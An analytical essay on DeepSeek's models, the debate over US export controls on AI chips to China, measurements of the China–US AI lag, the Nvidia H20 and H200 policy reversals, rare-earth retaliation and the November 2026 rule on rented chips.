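On 27 November 2024, Schneider and several colleagues published ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview Liang Wenfeng gave in China that July. Liang ran High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek. The introduction called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" two months before the company alarmed stock market investors.

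Liang said that money "has never been the problem for us"; the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and getting less out of their data doubled it again. This estimate is about efficiency, separate from how many chips the labs had. So in mid-2024 DeepSeek's founder thought Chinese labs were less efficient than American ones, the opposite of what many people concluded from his company's work six months later.

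James Wang wrote in ChinaTalk's comments that the interview had changed his mind. He recalled saying on the show that China "would be lagging for a while" and quoted a passage of his own words. He dated the passage to October 2023, but it comes from ChinaTalk's September interview with Wang, which is how the commenter can be identified. In the published transcript, Wang explains why China would lag but doesn't say for how long. In his comment, he maintained that he "wasn't precisely wrong", but wrote that catching up with something known to be possible is easier than doing it first. He also wrote that China's rules had become clearer, and he saw a change of culture in Liang, who talked about building human-level AI and hired people who cared more about hard problems than about money.

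### What V3 and R1 achieved

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before answering, and it can notice a mistake and go back. OpenAI had introduced the first such models in September 2024 without explaining how it trained them. DeepSeek published R1's training method and released the model for anyone to download.

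The method was mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years in its policy teams, told Schneider (2025) in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* that many outsiders had expected OpenAI's technique to be fancier. DeepSeek showed that the simple approach worked, even in a version of R1 that did not start by imitating human examples. Brundage put R1 about two months behind OpenAI's o1, which is right for the previews, released in September and November. The finished R1 came close to o1, scoring about three points lower on the index Epoch AI uses to compare models.

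The reported $5.6 million cost of training V3 caught the public's attention. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or roughly two months on 2,000 chips, by $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run. Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers writing as guests on ChinaTalk, pointed out that it leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, data and infrastructure setup. It also excludes the further computing needed to turn V3 into R1. Comparing it with an American company's whole AI budget therefore makes no sense.

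V3 still took little computation to train for what it could do. Epoch AI estimates that it used about a sixth as much as GPT-4. V3's March 2025 update scored almost 11 points higher than the original GPT-4, which was by then two years old.

### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

The Nasdaq fell by more than 3% on 27 January. Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up. Engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, but Chinese engineers were short of chips, so they found ways to train good models with less. According to the paper, when China eventually makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better methods.

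Brundage had already responded to a similar argument in his interview with Schneider. He accepted that the shortage had pushed DeepSeek to be efficient, but argued that an efficient lab still gains from more chips because it can run more experiments, train for longer and make many attempts at a hard problem. If fewer chips were better, he asked, why not take away American companies' chips too? He also saw R1 as an early step in a new approach, which labs with more chips could take further and faster.

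His last argument was a thought experiment in which both countries had the same superintelligent model, already made as small as possible. The country with more chips could run more copies, so it would not have to choose between curing cancer and improving its cyber capabilities.

All this shows that DeepSeek would have been better off with more chips in 2025. But Brookings was making a claim about what engineers learn over several years, and they may learn more with fewer chips even if more chips would give them better results now. Its idea that China would keep the benefit is weaker, because DeepSeek published its methods and American labs could use them on far larger clusters. Heim and Huang distinguished between an "access effect", where better methods let smaller players reach a given level, and a "performance effect", where the same methods let the biggest players go further.

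Heim and Huang mainly argued that it was too early to judge the controls. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, which the 2022 rules still allowed and which did this work about as well as the H100. They said real restrictions began only in October 2023, and even those would take time to matter because Chinese companies were still using data centres they had filled with chips before then. The controls would be tested when these companies needed to replace or expand those data centres, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands of chips.

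They also doubted that a shortage of chips explained DeepSeek's efficiency. The company had owned Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had 50,000 H800s, and it probably needed many of these chips to learn, by trial and error, how to use fewer. They thought export controls could hinder an industry more than a single training run, since AI companies use 60–80% of their compute to serve users.

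"Too early to tell" was a fair answer in January 2025, but a defender of the controls could give it every year. Almost two years later, the lag in models had not clearly grown. Heim and Huang can reply that the controls had still not been fully tested, because Chinese labs went on renting chips abroad, a gap in the rules that they and Schneider had named. That reply supports chip controls in principle more than it supports the ones Washington had.

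Kevin Xu, an investor who had worked at GitHub, gave Schneider another explanation in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, recorded a week after the Brundage interview. He thought DeepSeek's success came largely from how it was organised. High-Flyer's money meant DeepSeek did not have to sell anything. High-Flyer had run its own data centre since about 2019, as trading firms do, and its engineers could program Nvidia's chips at a lower level than most AI developers do. Staff could try an idea without waiting weeks for chips.

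This weakens the Brookings argument but doesn't refute it, because much of that skill, though not all, came before the controls. Xu also praised the way DeepSeek managed traffic between chips. The H800 was handicapped by slow links, so this is the skill DeepSeek is most likely to have developed because of the controls.

Xu also concluded that people should "pause before extrapolating" from such an unusual company to the rest of China. Brookings, by contrast, was sure that other Chinese firms were developing efficient methods too, and was right. By November 2025 Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector. In mid-2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself, according to ChinaTechNews'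 *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

### Schneider's own view

Schneider firmly supported export controls. He rushed out the Brundage transcript because "terrible takes can't stand uncorrected", and he argued that if the controls were useless, "no one would want to buy the chips". Like Brundage's question about taking chips away from American companies, this argument shows that chips are valuable but doesn't establish whether withholding them does more good than harm.

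He was more critical of how Washington had justified the policy, calling the Biden administration "somewhat disingenuous" for presenting the controls as purely military when the larger prize was economic growth. He wanted America to have "a hundred von Neumanns rather than five", meaning many copies of a brilliant machine working across the economy.

Some of what he told Xu is harder to reconcile with this. He said there was "still lots of compute available" in China even if the controls tightened, because local governments and big technology companies had chips to spare. A larger partner might offer DeepSeek ten times its computing budget. If so, the controls were not what held DeepSeek back in early 2025, despite what Liang said about them. Schneider also found "something really sad" in how politics had turned such impressive work into a threat.

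In his notes to the Liang interview, he wrote that China might do better in AI than in chips because making advanced chips takes years of industry experience, whereas "a really sharp and hungry 20something" can improve an algorithm. This builds on his 2022 remark that cheaper training might make compute matter less, and it helps explain how DeepSeek could thrive while SMIC struggled.

His one new prediction was that Beijing would stop companies from releasing models openly as they became powerful enough to cause serious harm. That had not happened by April 2026, when DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still free to download. He gave no date, but models have become much more capable since he made the prediction.

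### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. For every day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long ago an American model first beat it by more than a point. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a good enough model, and then drops. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months.

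CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month of its release. On nine benchmarks, the model performed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Digital Today. GPT-5 had come out in August 2025, so V4 Pro was eight months behind.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that models arrive in jumps and rarely have identical scores, so the measured lag depends on which two are compared. Comparing a Chinese model with the American one scoring just above it makes the lag too short, while using the one just below makes it too long. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

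A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. From late 2024, the best models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that the best openly released models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, trail the best closed models by four months on average. Those four months amount to eight points, which would have taken almost seven months to gain at the earlier pace, so the open models may be closer in time without being much closer in ability.

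Other measures make the two countries look nearly level. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, and by October it was around 3% according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a state newspaper. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and Alibaba's 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that a voter prefers the stronger model is

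1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−54/400)) ≈ 0.58.

So Alibaba's model would win about 42% of the time. But like ChinaTalk's office tasks, votes on everyday questions reveal little about problems that only one of the models can solve.

In the newest estimate given in months, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). This is a projection, whereas CAISI's estimate of eight months came from testing.

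### Months behind in models, far behind in compute

Chinese models lag by only eight months even though Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. This is partly because leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips, some of them rented abroad. Training a single model also takes only a small part of a country's compute, so China can fall far behind in the number of people it serves with AI and still have enough chips for a few good models.

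Extra compute also improves models less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi 145, a difference of about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

All these comparisons use models that the public can try. Heim and Huang noted that American companies keep some of their best work private, so the true lag is probably longer than the measured one.

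Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger model, also makes the gap harder to measure. A Chinese lab that trains on answers from an American model gets some of the benefit of American compute without owning the chips, so its score overstates what it could have done alone. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. Distillation can keep a lab close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake because it depends on someone else building the better model first.

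When Schneider asked in January 2025 whether China could piggyback on American models in this way, Brundage replied that companies would adapt. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their defences against distillation, and the US government has restricted Chinese access to data centres abroad. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), these measures together are delaying models such as GLM-5.5 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

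Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This estimate supports Brundage, Heim and Huang on the value of compute, and suggests that rented chips did much to keep the lag short. If the lag now grows, it will be hard to tell how much is due to losing chips and how much to losing American models to learn from.

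## The H20 reversals of 2025 and the politics of the controls

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it allowed the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Schneider had written in 2022 that a Republican president would almost certainly tighten the controls. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in August 2025, he discussed the reversal with Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND.

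### A chip built to fit the rules

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, and released it early the next year. The rules limited a chip's processing power but not the speed of its memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 less processing power than the H100 but faster memory. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against about 990 trillion for the H100. Multiplying 148 by 16 bits gives 2,368, just under the 2023 rules' threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its size. But the H20 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory to the H100's five, and reads them at 4 terabytes a second rather than 3.35.

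Fast memory matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. If the weights take up 40 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 100 times a second and the H100 about 84 times, which limits how fast each can answer a single user. The H100 does better with many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them and the limit becomes calculation, which the H100 does faster. Training is also mostly calculation, and Heim agreed that the H20 was a poor training chip.

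He still thought Trump was wrong to call the H20 "obsolete". The work it does well had become more important since Nvidia designed it, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer and labs use models' output to train the next generation. Huawei's 910C read its memory at only 3.2 terabytes a second, and Huawei could no longer legally buy that memory.

### From ban to fee

The administration imposed the April ban through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company directly that it needs a licence and is quicker than a published rule. Heim called the ban "a big success". News of the reversal came on 15 July. The administration kept the licence requirement but began granting licences in early August, and Trump told reporters he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% and settled for 15%. Heim said accounts differed on whether the reversal was part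 of the trade talks with China. Schneider thought Trump had decided on his own "because Jensen got to him".

Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about spying through foreign chips, and the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over a suspected "kill switch". On 9 August state television ran a report about possible back doors in the H20. State media also complained that the chip wasted energy, because it performed 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, below the official target of 0.5.

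Miller offered three explanations, which could all be true. The security services might be paranoid, officials might want companies to buy from Huawei, or Beijing might be pressing Nvidia to lobby Washington for more. Schneider warned against taking the complaints at face value. If China seemed not to want the chips, selling them would look like a smaller concession, and he was sure Alibaba would buy them anyway. That autumn, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told him the refusal was most likely "a negotiating ploy" to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

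### Should America sell?

Nvidia has a serious case for selling. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA platform are not helping Huawei improve its own software, and each chip Nvidia sells in China may take a sale from Huawei. Huang said the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to get China "addicted" to American technology. Heim conceded that Huawei's software would be worse if fewer people used it.

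Heim doubted that Chinese companies would stay dependent on Nvidia. They would only have to move off its CUDA software once, he argued, and Google had already done so to use its own chips. Chinese companies were buying Huawei's Ascend chips as a hedge because they didn't know when Washington would cut them off again. He also said SMIC would keep improving by making phone chips, whatever happened to AI chips. He pointed to Volkswagen, which made a lot of money in China but did not stop the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD. Schneider also objected to Nvidia's figures, arguing that a smaller share of a market the controls had shrunk did not show that Huawei had filled the gap.

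Heim objected mainly to the quantity, saying a million H20s would be five times as many AI chips as Huawei could make in 2025. That ratio was based on the Commerce Department's low estimate of Huawei's output, and Epoch AI's later estimate reduces it to 1.25. Even so, a million H20s would have more than doubled China's supply of new AI chips, and they were strong in memory, which Huawei was short of.

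Heim said selling H20s would do little harm if AI would not be decisive for four or five years, because far better chips would have replaced them by then. But he thought AI could be a very big deal sooner than that, and preferred to limit the risk. Schneider found it odd that an administration seeking "AI dominance" would give up this leverage for money. He suggested asking China to stop harassing the Philippines, or spending the 15% on drones for Taiwan or better enforcement by BIS. Heim would have accepted the sale in return for a good security concession.

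They also discussed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's argument that China is less likely to invade Taiwan while it depends on chips made there. Schneider guessed that AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind, after things like the state of the army and whether the United States and Japan would fight. He added that a large American lead in AI might deter an invasion. Miller pointed out that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China go into phones and PCs, which the AI chip rules don't cover. This is a good reason to think that H20 sales would make little difference to the risk of war, but it doesn't refute Thompson's broader idea, since it means China still depends heavily on Taiwan.

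Heim cared more about high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking tools than about the H20. An H20 adds one chip to China's supply, but HBM would help Huawei build better chips of its own and eventually compete abroad. Beijing had reportedly asked for HBM in the trade talks, and Heim said he would have done the same in its place. Sales of EUV machines would have alarmed him even more. A shortage of HBM later held back Huawei's production, which suggests that his priorities were right.

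Miller added that a control on any product hurts its maker but protects the maker's other customers from Chinese competition. American AI companies therefore stood to gain from a ban on Nvidia's sales to China, yet few said so. Heim said this was because they depended on Nvidia for chips. Anthropic, which had spoken out, was moving to chips from Google and Amazon.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump approved the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with faster memory. It has a little under half the processing power of the Blackwell B200, whereas Heim had said that a chip for China should be about seven times worse than the best. BIS carried out the decision on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case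 review. According to the Federal Register, exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply and that the buyer in China had adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips.

Few H200s reached China. The first went to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, after China began licensing imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had American permission for perhaps 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China that month, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

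Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter, about 2% of its reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Washington offered a better chip and Beijing still kept most of the supply out of the mainland, so Beijing's reluctance in 2025 was more than a bargaining tactic. Schneider was right that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but he underestimated how much their government would restrict them. The outcome also weakens Nvidia's argument, because it is hard to make China dependent on chips that its government rations.

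Trump's clearest departure from Schneider's 2022 forecast was in AI chips. He also abandoned Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that BIS had issued in January 2025. But he kept the restrictions on HBM and on EUV machines, and in September 2025 his administration tightened the Entity List in a way that Biden's had not managed.

### Rare earths and "escalation dominance"

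Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could buy American goods unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too. Under the new "50% rule", the restrictions automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed firms. The US Treasury already applied the same test to financial sanctions. The week the rule came out, McGuire told Schneider it was "a good change", though he expected Chinese firms to set up shell companies to get around it.

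In the same interview he said that the United States had "escalation dominance" over China, meaning that if the two countries kept retaliating against each other, it could always do more damage than it suffered. China had restricted rare earths that April in response to Trump's tariffs, and American carmakers had warned that they would soon have to close factories for lack of magnets. McGuire said Washington could respond by cutting Chinese companies off from TSMC. BYD, for example, used 4 nm chips in its driver-assistance systems and could not get them at home. Washington could also bar Chinese banks from using the dollar. Schneider agreed, saying it "boggles the mind" that people thought America had lost the upper hand because China had found a way to hurt it.

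China announced much broader controls within weeks. They added five rare earths to the seven it had restricted in April, and for the first time covered foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October controls and BIS suspended the 50% rule, each for a year. In November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions to the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

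| Measure | Introduced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more, and on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US 50% rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

McGuire had allowed for this outcome, saying that Washington had been unwilling to use its advantage and that this had "reversed the dynamics". But willingness to accept harm is a large part of escalation dominance. Listing the ways the United States could hurt China doesn't show that it would come out ahead, since China could respond by shutting down American car factories. In 2025 Washington gave up a rule it had just published, while China kept its April licences, which still cover the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets.

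In 2022, Schneider underestimated Beijing's leverage. He expected a cut-off of rare earths to cause no more than a year of disruption before other countries filled the gap. He told McGuire that he had been sure China would retaliate in 2022 but had then seen little response. McGuire said that the controls had surprised Beijing, which had needed time to work out what tools it had, and that Trump's tariffs were a far bigger provocation.

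New sources of rare earths have been slow to develop. The US government made a deal with the American miner MP Materials in 2025, and that autumn Schneider still spoke as if some mines and Australian refineries would solve the problem. Twenty months after the April controls, China still refined more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In Schneider's defence, China has never cut off supply for long. A lasting embargo would give other countries a stronger reason to build refineries, but the 2025 restrictions won concessions well before any new refineries could have opened.

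### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies had other ways to get Nvidia's chips. In *No Red Flags* (4 December 2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the server and cooling. A million H100s is more than the H100 equivalent of Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

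SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate, but some of the evidence is public. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because China records servers by where they were made and Taiwan by where they were first sent. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Licensed H200s can explain only a small part of it.

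Renting chips in data centres abroad was legal and easier. In August 2025, Heim had recommended renting as "the best of both worlds", since an American cloud company could cut off a customer that misbehaved. That argument is much weaker when the provider is a local firm with little reason to check what its customers are doing.

One such firm was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) describes leaks in November 2026 that revealed a relationship between Huang and a Megaspeed executive whom officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. In its account, Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later with Trump's support. It quotes prepared remarks to Congress in which he denied giving her confidential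 information and said he had not believed she was a spy. It also reports his testimony that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued a rule against rented chips while Huang was out of his job. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which took effect on 19 November. In August 2025 Schneider had predicted that personal relations around Trump, including a misstep by Huang, might change policy more than any estimate of Huawei's output. The scandal fits that prediction well, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS had already been reviewing overseas rentals that summer.

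The rule applies to the chips rather than to the rental contract. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million, measured in bits × TOPS and totalled across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, each with the same processing power as an H100, so supplying the chips for a cluster that size would require a licence.

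Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days. China condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen to meet Xi, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

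Congress may go further. Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation. The bills they name include the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control cloud access directly instead of through chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates what difference all this could make. Its authors are Ben Reynolds and Reva Goujon, who had been on Schneider's panel in 2022. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including rented and smuggled chips. By that measure, the American lead is much smaller than Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in production.

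In their first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, much as Heim had suggested. The American lead peaks at seven times in 2027, then falls by 2030 to five times if Chinese chipmaking struggles and three times if it does well. In the second, Washington ends H200 sales and enforces the limits on smuggling and renting. The lead reaches 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese chipmaking struggles, but only five if it does well.

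Strict enforcement therefore achieves much more if China cannot make many chips of its own, which supports Heim's view that memory and tools matter more than any one Nvidia chip. The case for tighter controls also depends on how quickly AI progresses. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of tighter controls, including Anthropic, expect AI systems to be building their own successors soon, which would make a lead in 2027 unusually valuable. Huang expects more gradual progress and thinks tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance.

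Goujon and Reynolds think Washington will most likely muddle along between the two scenarios, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. The suspensions of the 50% rule and of China's October rare earth controls both end on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before the deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences.
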